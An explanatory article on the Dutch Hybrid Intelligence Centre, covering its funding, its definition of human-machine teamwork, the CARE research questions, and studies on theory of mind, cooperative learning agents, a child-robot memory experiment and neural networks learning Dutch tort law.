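# The Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a Dutch research programme on AI that works with people

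## The programme, its organisation and its definition of hybrid intelligence

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people. It is a consortium of universities headquartered at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU). The programme runs for ten years, and the Dutch government funds it with a grant of about 20 million euros. Its members study how people and machines can form teams, in work that spans machine learning, logic, psychology, law and ethics. They use "hybrid intelligence" to mean a combination of human and machine intelligence that adds to what people can do instead of replacing them.

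### The grant and the people it pays for

The Centre's funding comes from the Gravitation programme (*Zwaartekracht* in Dutch), through which the state supports consortia doing long-term fundamental research. The research council NWO runs the selection and its board advises the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, according to Dialogic's *Evaluation of the gravity programme* (2023). Between 2012 and 2023, 38 consortia received 850 million euros over six rounds, according to Dialogic's *Evaluation of the Gravity Programme* (2024). That is an average of about 22 million each, which makes the Centre a fairly ordinary recipient by size. It won its grant on 30 August 2019. That round awarded about 113 million euros to six programmes, according to Delft Design for Values's *DDfV Researchers Co-Applicants in Two New NWO Gravitation Programmes* (2019).

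The University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019) gives the sum as "nearly EUR 20 million", while Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* gives it as 19 million. TU Delft reported a kick-off meeting on 2 December, three months after the award, and the work began in 2020.

Six universities founded the consortium: the VU, the University of Amsterdam, Delft University of Technology, and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*, so later descriptions refer to seven universities.

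Van Harmelen's slides *Hybrid Intelligence* (about 2025) list 50 faculty members and three cohorts of PhD students and postdocs. The first cohort had 30 people (2020–2023), the second added 20 (2023–2026), and the Centre was about to hire 25 more for 2025–2028. ILLC's *PhD Position on Neuro-symbolic AI in Hybrid Intelligence, Amsterdam (the Netherlands)* (2025) advertised one of the vacancies in the third cohort. Applications closed in May 2025 and the position lasts four years, so whoever took it will finish at about the time the grant ends.

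Published totals for the Centre's PhD students and postdocs disagree. In April 2020 Frank van Harmelen, the VU computer scientist who was the main applicant, planned for more than 50 PhD students and postdocs over the ten years, in Amsterdam Data Science's *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*. EurAI's *Distinguished Service Award 2025*, the citation for a prize he later won, gives 75 PhD students. That matches the total for all three cohorts if postdocs are counted as students and the last 25 places as filled. In September 2023 he mentioned "around eighty PhD students" in Ammodo's *Frank van Harmelen on how humans and machines can work together successfully*, but the Centre's own positions then came to 50 at most, because recruitment for the second cohort had only begun that year. Perhaps he included students in the member groups who were funded by other grants, but he did not say so.

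Van Harmelen directed the Centre from 2020. According to VU Amsterdam, Catholijn Jonker took a chair there one day a week in July 2025 to lead the Centre. Jonker, a professor at Delft, had been one of Van Harmelen's five co-applicants. The speaker's biography for her September 2025 keynote, *Hybrid Human-AI Intelligence to Strengthen the Reflective and Learning Capacity of Organisations*, lists her as the Centre's coordinator.

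A search found no mid-term evaluation of the Centre by NWO, so outsiders have little evidence of whether its programme is on course. The closest substitute is a review of progress by two Centre members, Hayley Hung and Bart Verheij. According to the University of Groningen's summary, *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023), the first PhD students had nearly finished and concrete results would soon follow. Dialogic's 2024 evaluation covers the Gravitation programme as a whole. Dialogic judged the scientific quality of the consortia favourably, but found that NWO's expectations of them could be clearer and suggested that target values might help.

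The Centre did propose its own measures. Cultural AI's *Hybrid Intelligence* mentions a public version of the grant proposal that contains the evaluation metrics and the original division into research lines, but the same search did not find the document. How to measure hybrid intelligence was still unsettled in April 2024, more than four years into the programme, when Utrecht University's *Postdoc in the Science of Hybrid Intelligence* advertised for someone to define levels of hybrid intelligence and ways to measure them.

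### What the definition requires

Hybrid intelligence is hard to measure partly because its definition contains more than one standard. The definition comes from *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), the team's first published paper, which 26 researchers wrote for the magazine *Computer*. The paper defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments human intellect and capabilities instead of replacing them, in order to make meaningful decisions, perform appropriate actions, and achieve goals "unreachable by either humans or machines alone".

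To meet the "augmenting instead of replacing" part of the definition, a team has to do better than the unaided person. Suppose a doctor finds 80 of 100 tumours, a program finds 90, and the doctor with the program finds 85. The team meets this part of the definition because the program has augmented the doctor, even though the patients would have done better with the program alone.

The definition also calls for meaningful decisions and appropriate actions. Akata and colleagues want hybrid systems to respect ethical, legal and societal considerations, so a fast or accurate team can still fail to meet the definition.

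The last clause is the most demanding. To show synergy, meaning that it beats the better of its two members, the team in the illustration would have to find more than 90 tumours. Even that may not count as a goal "unreachable" by either alone, because a somewhat better result can still be within one member's reach. Whether a team meets the clause also depends on the date, because machines can do more alone as they improve. The same unchanged team may have met the definition in 2020 and no longer meet it now.

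Members of the Centre have not always kept to this clause. The short definition in VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence*, which partner universities repeat nearly word for word, includes expanding human intellect but omits the unreachable goals. Yet the University of Groningen's 2019 announcement claimed synergy, promising teams that perform better than people or computers separately, and Jonker claimed the same for knowledge-intensive work in 2025.

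The agenda's own scenarios are at the lower end. In one of them, a scientist at a drug company asks a virtual assistant about a compound. The assistant searches dozens of databases and writes to researchers who have published relevant papers, leaving out those who work for competitors. Together, the scientist and the assistant conclude that the compound has already failed in earlier research. This takes a day instead of weeks, which is a real gain, but the scientist could have reached the same conclusion alone. Akata and colleagues call the scenarios preliminary.

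### Two other meanings of "hybrid"

In much of AI research, "hybrid" refers to a combination of techniques within an AI system. Neuro-symbolic AI, for example, combines neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with explicit symbols such as rules, logic or graphs of facts, and need not involve people. Maaike de Boer, a researcher at the Dutch applied-research organisation TNO and a member of the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, uses "hybrid AI" in roughly this way in TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), where she contrasts it with the purely data-driven AI of the large technology companies. She then mentions the Centre separately.

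Neuro-symbolic AI and hybrid intelligence are easy to confuse because many of the same people work on both. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *PhD Position on Neuro-symbolic AI in Hybrid Intelligence* argues that, because people communicate in symbols and learning systems run on components that are not symbolic, a machine with both should be easier to work with. On this view, neuro-symbolic AI is a means to hybrid intelligence. The definition of hybrid intelligence would hold even if neuro-symbolic AI turned out to be a poor way to achieve it.

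Human-in-the-loop machine learning is closer to what the Centre wants, because a person takes part, typically by labelling examples or correcting a model's output so that the model improves. Akata and colleagues say their idea of collaboration goes beyond this "by aiming for reciprocity between human and computer agents". They borrow the term from the study of human cooperation, where reciprocity helps to explain why people help one another. A reciprocal machine would know how its partner's skills differ from its own, offer support before anyone asks, and recognise the social norms that make people willing to cooperate, none of which a person who only labels data gets in return.

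The distinction is less sharp in practice. The same article calls for human experts "in the loop" to stop organisations from using a system for tasks at which it is not competent. This is supervision, which could be extensive without any reciprocity.

### The four CARE questions

Akata and colleagues based their research programme on a comparison of human and machine strengths. In 2020 they judged that machines already surpassed people in many pattern recognition, reasoning and optimisation tasks, but fell short on common sense and on four abilities that people bring to teamwork. The Centre made those four abilities requirements for its systems, which should be collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable (CARE).

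The question about collaboration is how to develop AI systems that work in synergy with people. One problem it raises is how to design a computational theory of mind, a representation of what another agent believes and wants, that people and machines could use to plan their work together.

Adaptivity concerns how such systems can learn from people and their surroundings. Teams, tasks and preferences change, so developers cannot fix a system's competence in advance. One of the agenda's research questions is how a system can absorb such changes without relearning everything each time. Akata and colleagues see a tension with safety, since a system that is free to adapt may adapt in unwanted ways. They suggest limits on learning, which developers could build into the rewards, write as symbolic rules, or impose on how the system explores.

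The question for responsibility is how to ensure that systems behave ethically. The agenda separates ethics *in* design, the care developers take while building a system, from ethics *by* design, the system's own reasoning about the consequences of its actions. One question for ethics in design is how best to verify an agent's architecture and behaviour to prove its ethical "scope". Five years later, van Harmelen thought responsibility had probably been the hardest of the four. In VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in the Knowledge Graph Insights podcast* (2025), he reports progress on the other three, but says the idea of a shared set of norms within a team had proved "quite elusive" and hard to make "computationally concrete".

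Explainability, finally, concerns how AI systems and people can share and explain their awareness, goals and strategies to each other. One question is how to evaluate the quality and strength of an explanation, which matters because an explanation can please a user without being a good one. Explainability becomes harder to achieve when systems adapt successfully. To find out why a system that keeps learning gave a certain piece of advice in March, a person needs a record of what it had learned by then, and the system's architecture has to keep that record.

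### Reception and the HHAI conference

Other scientists have cited the agenda "hundreds of times", according to VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, in which van Harmelen says the agenda helped the topic gain momentum. The count is the university's own, and citations cannot show how much the agenda contributed. Interest in the subject was already growing when the Centre began. Holger Hoos, a Leiden professor who co-wrote the agenda, said at the time of the award that the project was "strongly informed" by a European focus on human-centred AI, as Leiden University reported. Van Harmelen told Ammodo that similar work was going on elsewhere under other names, for instance at Stanford. The University of Oulu in Finland also uses the name, for its Hybrid Intelligence research programme, and began to collaborate with the VU in December 2023.

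The Centre's team organised the first conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI) at the VU in 2022. The next two were in Munich and Malmö, and the fourth was in Pisa from 9 to 13 June 2025 (see the record for *Towards Hybrid Intelligence in Learning Organizations*, Tan, Aartsen and colleagues, 2025). The fifth was at the two free universities in Brussels from 6 to 10 July 2026.

The HHAI call for papers describes a single-track, in-person meeting. It invites work from AI, philosophy and the social sciences, and accepts full papers of twelve pages, shorter "blue sky" papers that present visionary ideas, and reports of work in progress.

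VU Amsterdam's *Chiara, Giacomo and Tommaso at HHAI 2026* (2026) describes the third workshop on "frictional design", held in Brussels. Frictional design deliberately puts small obstacles in an interface, whereas software is usually meant to be effortless. One contribution applied the idea to language models for scientists, so that scientists would rely on the models only as far as is appropriate. At the main conference, Chiara Natali presented a paper that describes hybrid intelligence as the successor to cybernetics and to early work on human-computer interaction and computer-supported cooperative work.

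## Collaboration and adaptation: modelling a partner and learning from one

Two of the four CARE properties, collaboration and adaptivity, depend on what a machine can work out about its partner and learn from that partner. In his slides on the Centre, van Harmelen illustrates them with three experiments: simulated players that model each other's beliefs, a pair of cannons that learn to shoot together, and a robot that remembers what children have told it. Only the robot study had people and a machine interact directly as partners.

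### Theory of mind in a guessing game

Theory of mind has different orders, which rock-paper-scissors can illustrate. Suppose Anna and Ben have played many rounds and both have mostly chosen paper.

- With zero-order theory of mind, Anna looks only at what Ben has done. She expects paper again and plays scissors.
- With first-order theory of mind, she also considers what Ben believes and wants. He has seen her play paper and wants to beat it, so he will probably play scissors, and she plays rock.
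- With second-order theory of mind, she considers what Ben thinks about her. If he expects her to answer his paper with scissors, he will play rock, so she plays paper.

The winning move depends on how Ben reasons, which Anna cannot see. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij of the University of Groningen, describes software agents that use experience to estimate how an opponent reasons. An agent predicts the opponent's move separately with each order available to it, and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1 to each order above zero. If that confidence is *c*, the agent multiplies its existing probabilities for the opponent's moves by 1 − *c*, then adds *c* to the probability of the predicted move.

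In one of the paper's examples, a first-order agent judges from past play that its opponent will choose rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. On that evidence alone, its best move is paper. But when it uses first-order reasoning, the agent predicts with a confidence of 0.9 that the opponent will play paper. This changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02, so the agent plays scissors. After each round, it raises its confidence if the prediction was right and lowers it if not. It raises its confidence in a higher order of reasoning only when no lower order made the same correct prediction, which makes it less likely to overestimate its opponent.

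De Weerd and his colleagues set agents one order apart against each other in four competitive games. The games were rock-paper-scissors, two versions of it with five moves, and Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens worth 1 to 5, plays one per round, and wins the round if their token is higher. A player who moves at random breaks even on average in all four games, so a positive score means an agent has found and exploited a pattern.

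In rock-paper-scissors, first-order agents beat zero-order opponents on average as long as their learning speed was above 0.1. Learning speed runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much more weight an agent gives the latest round than earlier ones. Second-order agents beat first-order ones by a slightly smaller margin. Third-order agents had only a small edge over second-order ones, and between fourth- and third-order agents, the faster learner won. The gain from third-order reasoning was also small with five moves and in Limited Bidding, which suggests that having only three moves was not what limited it.

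A third-order agent struggles to model a second-order opponent because the opponent keeps changing strategy. Once the third-order agent plays in a second-order way, none of the opponent's predictions come true. The opponent loses confidence in them, falls back on zero-order play, and then works its way up again. The gains from theory of mind also shrank in the five-move version, where opponents are less predictable because every move has two equally good replies. In simple games like rock-paper-scissors, an agent seemed to benefit more from remembering its opponent's past moves than from representing the opponent's mind.

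No person played in any of these simulations. Van Harmelen's slides cite the 2013 paper for the claims that second-order theory of mind also helps in cooperative and mixed-motive situations, and that agents with deeper theory of mind support people better in negotiation. The paper tested neither claim and left teamwork and negotiation to future work. The same three researchers, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, then studied trade, where both sides can gain. In *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind* (2014), they similarly found that first-order and second-order reasoning helped simulated traders, with diminishing returns beyond that. A separate NWO grant to Verbrugge funded the 2013 study, which predates the Centre by seven years.

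### How much theory of mind do people need from a partner?

Researchers in Leiden and Groningen have since become more doubtful about higher-order theory of mind. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) review what is known about it in people and machines. The Centre's grant funded the work, according to the version in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025).

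Some of the reviewed research involved people. In the negotiation game Coloured Trails, the benefit of theory of mind dropped off after three levels of recursion, whether agents negotiated with each other or with a person. The Mod game, a numerical relative of rock-paper-scissors, takes less mental effort, and people seem to go a little deeper in it, to level three or four. When the payoffs are more complicated, people sometimes struggle with second-order reasoning, although step-by-step training helps. An agent may therefore misread an ordinary partner if it assumes very sophisticated reasoning.

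The review also gives examples of programs that don't use explicit theory of mind. A statistical model trained on records of human play did about as well at Coloured Trails as an agent that reasons about its partner. The chess program Maia imitates players of a given strength, and in positions with several sensible moves it predicts the human choice about half the time. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that AI systems rely on scripts and rules of thumb by default, and reason actively about a partner's mind only when they have to. This considerably qualifies the Centre's agenda, which Verbrugge also co-wrote and which calls a theory of mind "essential for effective cooperation".

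One such shortcut is common ground, the knowledge that partners already share. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn studied it in *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (2024), using a model inspired by a collaborative card game. As the title indicates, the partners were software agents, so the study is not evidence about people.

The Leiden group has also tested language models. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) gave 11 models and children aged 7 to 10 the same tests, covering non-literal language and beliefs about beliefs. They rewrote standard tests to see how robust the models were, and asked both open and closed questions. GPT models trained to follow instructions did better than the other models, and often better than the children.

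Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are little evidence of what current models can do. Van der Meulen and colleagues raise an objection that applies to newer models too. In children, success on these tests goes together with other milestones of social development, but no comparable evidence links a language model's score to how well it deals with people. Most of the tests also involve answering questions about a story from an observer's point of view, which a model may have learned to do from novels and online forums. A partner has to work out what someone believes while taking part in the situation.

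### Teaching two cannons to cooperate

A machine could also learn to cooperate from human guidance, without an explicit model of anyone's mind. Verma and Acar tried this in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, a paper for the first HHAI conference in 2022. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. They built a video game called Space Cannons, in which two cannons at the bottom of the screen fire continuously at descending spaceships. A separate learning agent aims each cannon. A ship takes 160 hits to destroy, usually more than one cannon can manage before the ship gets past. The game ends when 30 ships have escaped.

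The score depends on how evenly the agents share the work. For each destroyed ship, an agent's contribution is its share of the hits. The cooperation factor α is 1 minus the difference between the two contributions, and each agent receives α × its contribution × 20 points. If the hits split evenly, α is 1 and each agent gets 10 points. If they split 60 to 40, α falls to 0.8 and the agents get 9.6 and 6.4 points, four fewer in total. The ordinary game score already rewards cooperation, and the study tested whether human input would speed up the learning.

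Verma and Acar compared three training signals. The baseline agents learned from the game score alone over 150 games. For the second signal, a volunteer watched the agents and pressed a key when they seemed to be cooperating, which added a point to the reward. The volunteer gave this feedback for at most the first 60 games. Feedback in only the first 10 or 20 games made little difference. The agents improved when they received feedback for 30 games or more, and with 60 they earned almost twice the baseline reward.

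The third signal came from two volunteers playing the game together without talking. The software recorded up to 200,000 steps of their play, each with the screen, the action, the reward and the next screen. Agents that drew half their training examples from these recordings and half from their own experience did somewhat better than the baseline, while agents that used only the recordings failed to learn to cooperate. The paper calls this method inverse reinforcement learning, which normally means inferring from people's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. The agents instead trained directly on the recorded steps, including the recorded rewards, much as they trained on their own experience.

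Van Harmelen sums up the result as "instruction > imitation > baseline". That ranking holds for the best version of each method, but it doesn't show that imitation failed on its own. The evidence is also thin, because one observer supplied all the feedback and the six amounts of feedback were successive stages of one training run rather than independent runs. Verma and Acar report no statistical tests, though they repeated the imitation experiment from different random starting points and got similar results.

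No person operated a cannon alongside an agent, either. The people taught two machines to cooperate, which is close to the human-in-the-loop learning that the Centre set out in its agenda to go beyond. It is unclear whether an agent trained this way would make a good partner for a human gunner, since it learned to anticipate another agent that was learning by the same method.

### A robot that remembers children

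Children tend to lose interest in a social robot once the novelty wears off. In *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) studied whether a robot that remembered its earlier conversations with children would hold their attention for longer.

Forty-six children at a Dutch school, nearly all aged 8 to 10, began a series of five conversations with a robot called Hero, spread over two months. Each conversation lasted about 15 minutes. Three professional writers helped to create the dialogue, which was structured like a television serial. Hero was training for the Robot Olympics and asked the child for help before each event. The robot ran the conversations by itself, while a researcher sat behind the child. Speech recognition was enough for 82% of the robot's 2,094 questions. For most of the others, the child chose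 an answer by pressing a button on the robot's foot.

The researchers assigned 24 children to the robot with memory and 22 to a control robot. From the second session, the robot with memory used the child's name, referred to things the child had said, and chose some topics to match the child's interests. For example, it might talk about sheep to a child who had mentioned liking them, while the control robot would talk about dogs. Child and robot also invented a secret handshake in the first session, which the robot with memory used to say hello and goodbye, while the control robot waved. The robot with memory personalised the interaction in these ways about once a minute. Conversations with the two robots were equally long.

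Two children in the control group dropped out after three sessions to concentrate on schoolwork, so the analysis covers 44. The table gives their answers after the last session, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Measure | With memory | Control | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to continue (median) | 4.8 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Closeness to the robot (mean) | 3.95 | 3.41 | Yes |
| Continuity between talks (median) | 4.75 | 3.50 | Yes |
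| Familiarity of the conversation (median) | 4.67 | 4.33 | No |
| Similarity to the robot (median) | 3.75 | 3.38 | No |

Willingness to continue was similar in the two groups for three sessions, then fell in the control group while the other children stayed interested. Closeness fell by more than half a point in both groups between the third and fifth sessions, so memory slowed the decline but did not make the children feel closer over time. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that the children may have rated an imagined friendship at first and their actual one later. They also point out that the difference in continuity mostly confirms that the children noticed the memory.

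They also had one coder score the children's gaze and facial expressions from video clips. On average 44% of the children smiled at the secret handshake, against 14% at the control robot's wave. When the robot recalled something personal, 36% smiled, against 6% at a generic remark. But the children did not tell the robot with memory more about themselves. The number of words in their answers to three open questions per session did not differ between the groups.

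The results are reasonable evidence that a robot can keep people engaged for two months by remembering them. They do not show that child and robot achieved anything together, because the conversations had no goal beyond the relationship. In the follow-up, *Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024), 113 children practised maths with a robot tutor over four sessions, with a nine-month break before the last one. Social personalisation helped sustain the relationship across the break, provided that the children noticed the robot's references to what they had said before. Personalised topics did not make them more interested in the lessons, perhaps because some of the robot's stored information was out of date by then.

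### Software for experiments with people

Experiments that pair people with learning agents take a lot of preparation. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a study from outside the Centre, participants controlled a chef in a shared task with agents based on language models. Each participant played three rounds with an agent that had a theory-of-mind capability and three with one that didn't. They knew the agents only by colour and answered a questionnaire after every round. The researchers needed a game, two agents, a message channel and a way to record everything.

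The Centre has funded software that would supply much of this. Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues (2025), in *SHARPIE*, describe a platform for experiments in which several people and several reinforcement-learning agents act together. It has four main parts:

- A wrapper connects it to existing learning algorithms and to simulated tasks, as long as the tasks follow the conventions of Gymnasium, a widely used standard.
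- Participants see the task in a web browser, where they can act, give feedback, or rank the behaviour of different agents.
- Communication channels carry messages between people and agents, initially short ones from a fixed set of symbols.
- Further tools record the data, run the experiment on a local or cloud computer, and connect to services that recruit participants.

This would let researchers keep the task the same and change only how people are involved. Aydın and colleagues list eight uses. In one, a person rewards an agent as it finds its way through a maze, much as the observer does in the cannon game. In another, several people teach agents by demonstration. Other uses give people a larger role. For example, a person and an agent take turns controlling the system, or people and agents chase prey together and tell each other what they intend to do. In the most elaborate use, villagers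 above and below a dam must agree with its operators on how much water to release, and an agent works out the possible compromises.

Existing software covers parts of this. HIPPO-Gym lets a person teach a single agent, while packages such as MAgent handle large numbers of agents but no people. The closest competitor, Interactive Gym, also combines people with multiple agents. Aydın and colleagues found it hard to judge exactly how it differs from SHARPIE because both were unfinished. They planned to implement only some of the eight uses at first. SHARPIE is meant for studying how people and learning agents work together, but the paper reports no experiments with participants.

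### Keeping an adaptive system safe and explicable

A platform of this kind could also help address the concern, raised in the agenda, about systems that keep adapting. Akata and colleagues proposed building limits into such systems' rewards, symbolic rules and exploration, and the cannons and the robot give some idea of how those limits would work.

A limit built into the reward makes an action less attractive but does not forbid it. An agent that gains 20 points from a harmful shortcut and loses 5 as a penalty will still take it. A reward given by a person also contains that person's mistakes. Verma and Acar expected their observer to react late and get tired, so they slowed the game down, added a 1.5-second pause after each destroyed ship, and let the observer take breaks. A surgeon or nurse could not slow down their work this way to give a machine better feedback.

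The robot Hero adapted to each child using explicit rules. It stored the child's answers in a database and used them to fill gaps in prepared sentences or select the next piece of dialogue. The writers kept to topics that would not draw out sensitive information. This made the robot's adaptation fairly safe and easy to trace. If it brought up sheep, for example, someone could look up the answer that prompted it. But the robot could adapt only in ways its makers had foreseen. Ligthart and colleagues think the restricted conversation may be one reason the children did not disclose more.

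Limiting exploration also has drawbacks. At the start of training, the cannon agents chose 99% of their moves at random, a share that gradually fell towards 10%. Random moves do no harm in a video game, but a hospital could not accept them. The cautious alternative is to learn only from recordings of competent people, but the agents trained that way failed in the cannon game. Verma and Acar think this was because the recordings covered too few of the situations the agents got into. A system that is not allowed to explore has to get that experience elsewhere, for instance from a simulator.

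Adaptation can also make a machine a worse partner. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, partners in a cooperative counting task could stop reasoning about each other once they had settled on a strategy, as long as neither the rules nor the partner changed. A machine that keeps learning breaks that condition, so the person has to work out again what it will do. In the Groningen simulations, even an agent with a higher order of theory of mind had difficulty modelling an opponent that kept switching strategy.

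The record of changes proposed in the agenda would be more informative for some systems than for others. Verma and Acar saved their agents' neural networks every ten games during the feedback phase, so someone could find out roughly which version made a given move, but not why. The agents of de Weerd and colleagues are easier to interpret because their confidence in each order of reasoning is a single number. But van der Meulen and colleagues warn that such recursive models usually assume a rational partner, and so are likely to go wrong with people who take shortcuts. Akata and colleagues also want systems to report their changes to users, so that users can give useful feedback. Neither the cannon agents nor Hero did this.

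## Responsibility and explanation, from a rule of Dutch law to diabetes care

Responsibility concerns whether a system behaves as it should, which people cannot determine from a record of how it has changed. They also need explanations they can use to check its behaviour. Centre researchers have worked on both responsibility and explanation, first with legal rules simple enough to write as formulas, and later in software for people with type 2 diabetes.

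### Why norms are hard to formalise

The Centre's agenda separated the care that developers take from a system's own ethical reasoning. Cor Steging, then a PhD candidate at Groningen and the Centre, divided the problem differently in *Responsible AI* (2022), the slides for a talk. Steging distinguished the ethical question of how the AI should behave from the engineering question of how to make it behave that way.

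Developers' responsibility is partly legal, because someone has to pay when a semi-autonomous system does harm. Akata and colleagues mention several proposals, including strict liability for manufacturers, a reversed burden of proof and compulsory certification. Designers also have to choose concrete requirements that put abstract values into practice. For a hospital robot, privacy might mean deleting each conversation after a day, or keeping it where only the patient can read it.

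Programmers of systems that reason about norms can encode a moral theory or let users state their own norms while using the system. The second approach suits personal technology, where the right way to support someone depends heavily on the situation. Encoding has worked best in administrative law, where software has long applied formal versions of benefit and tax legislation. However, a person first has to interpret the facts, and writing out the rules is slow and a well-known bottleneck.

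A team's norms are harder still, since usually nobody has written them down. Suppose a care team expects its members to warn each other when a patient gets worse. A program would need to know how much worse, whom to warn, and whether the patient's wish for privacy comes first. Colleagues settle such things by judgement, and may disagree or change their minds. This helps explain why van Harmelen found responsibility the hardest of the four CARE properties. Even so, in the extract published by VU Amsterdam, he calls the attention to responsibility a strength of European AI.

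### A network learns the law on wrongful acts

A written rule avoids some of these difficulties. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, used the Dutch rule on wrongful acts to test whether a neural network that gives the right answers has also learned the right reasons. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the civil code determine when a person has to repair damage. In the formal model, the duty exists only if all of these conditions hold:

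- Someone has suffered damage.
- The act caused the damage.
- The act was unlawful, because it violated a right, a statutory duty, or unwritten law on proper social conduct. In the model, a justification can excuse a violation of a right or a statutory duty.
- The act is imputable to the person, through fault, by law or by common opinion.
- If the act violated a statutory duty, the purpose of that duty was to prevent this kind of damage.

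Ten true-or-false facts decide the outcome, which gives 1,024 possible cases. In 112 of them there is a duty to repair. One of the ten facts is whether someone breached proper social conduct. This is the most elusive norm, and a person has to judge whether it was breached before the model can be applied.

The researchers generated cases from the model and trained small networks on the facts and outcomes, without giving them the rule. They then compared the networks' performance on ordinary test cases with their performance on special test sets for unlawfulness and imputability. In the imputability set, every other condition holds, so the outcome depends on imputability alone. This is similar to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time.

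The table gives mean accuracies over 50 runs for the network with three hidden layers. The last column is the score for answering "duty to repair" every time.

| Test set | Trained on 5,000 cases | Trained on 500 cases | Always "duty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases, half with a duty | 99.9% | 98.2% | 50% |
| All 1,024 possible cases | 99.8% | 96.8% | 10.9% |
| Unlawfulness | 99.7% | 93.0% | 66.7% |
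| Imputability | 99.5% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

With 5,000 training cases, the network learned the rule almost perfectly, but a simple lookup table would probably have been enough with that much data. Training on 500 cases is closer to real life, since they covered only about 35% of the possible combinations. The network trained on them scored 91.5% on imputability, only four percentage points more than the 87.5% it would have scored by ignoring the condition altogether.

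Steging and colleagues report that the network was always correct when the act was imputable, but wrongly predicted a duty in 87.5% of the cases where it was not. These figures are slightly inconsistent with the accuracy of 91.5%, because that many errors would have lowered it to 89%. At 91.5%, the network would have got about 68% of the non-imputable cases wrong. With either error rate, it had largely failed to learn the imputability condition.

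An invented case shows how this can go unnoticed. An adult deliberately throws a stone through a neighbour's window, and the network correctly predicts that the adult must pay. Dutch law does not impute wrongful acts to children under 14, so if a nine-year-old throws the stone, the child has no duty to pay, though the parents may. A network that has not learned imputability still predicts that the child must pay. Its answer about the adult was correct, but it used only damage, causation and unlawfulness, which are not enough to justify that answer.

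Ordinary tests rarely catch this mistake, because most cases without a duty fail several conditions. If the child's stone had missed the window, there would have been no damage, and the network's answer would have been right again. Of the 912 cases without a duty, only 16 fail on imputability alone, so a network that had learned everything except imputability would score 98.4% on all 1,024 cases.

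### Better training data as a remedy

The same problem had appeared in an older example, a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Eligibility depends on six conditions. One sets the pension age at 60 for women and 65 for men, and another requires the visitor to live within 50 miles of an in-patient but at least 50 miles from an out-patient. Steging and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 2,400 cases. It scored 99% on ordinary tests, but only 52% and 50% on special tests for the age and distance conditions, about what guessing would give.

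They then changed the training data so that every ineligible person failed on exactly one condition, which meant the network could no longer score well by learning only some of the rules. Its scores on the special tests rose to about 86%, while its accuracy on ordinary data fell from 99% to 96%. With 50,000 training cases of this kind, it scored above 97% on all the tests, whereas with the same amount of ordinary data it scored 60% and 64% on the special tests.

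*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, a 2023 follow-up by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, deals with Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. They generated artificial cases from a model that legal experts had helped to build, with 32 basic facts and five issues that together decide whether there was a violation. They scored the networks with a correlation measure on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Tailored training data raised the score on the two hardest issues from 93 to 98 and from 95 to 99. This time the overall score also improved slightly.

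The remedy helped most when there were few training cases, and it still helped when some facts were missing or when the researchers had flipped up to about 30% of the facts. But all these cases were artificial. A more basic limit is that someone has to know which conditions ought to matter in order to design the special tests. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that where the whole rule is known, as in their experiments, a program that applies it directly would do better than the network. The method should be most useful when experts know some of the conditions that matter but could not write the whole rule, and it offers little help with a team norm that nobody can yet state.

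The group has since built tests for language models on the same principle. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) generated puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying. For example, Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and so on. A witness is credible unless a credible witness calls them a liar, so in a single chain the train is late if the number of witnesses is odd. GPT-4o did fairly well on odd chains and badly on even chains of four or more witnesses. It tended to answer as if the first witness were credible, which gives the right answer in every odd chain even if the model hasn't followed the accusations.

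OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 single chains it received but made some mistakes on a harder set with several lines of accusation. These models are now long outdated, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The test design remains more useful, because new puzzles with known answers make it harder for a model to succeed by having seen the test before.

### Do explanations help people to catch mistakes?

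An explanation ought to reveal this kind of faulty reasoning. In the 2020 agenda, Akata and colleagues wrote optimistically that studies "consistently show" that explanations increase both users' trust and their ability to judge whether an algorithm's decision is correct. They cited no study for that sentence, and one effect can occur without the other.

Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a user accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 78 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Trust has gone up, since the user now accepts 96 pieces of advice instead of 80, but the user catches only 2 of the 20 mistakes, down from 10. Researchers who measured only trust would count the explanations as a success, although the user makes 80 good decisions either way.

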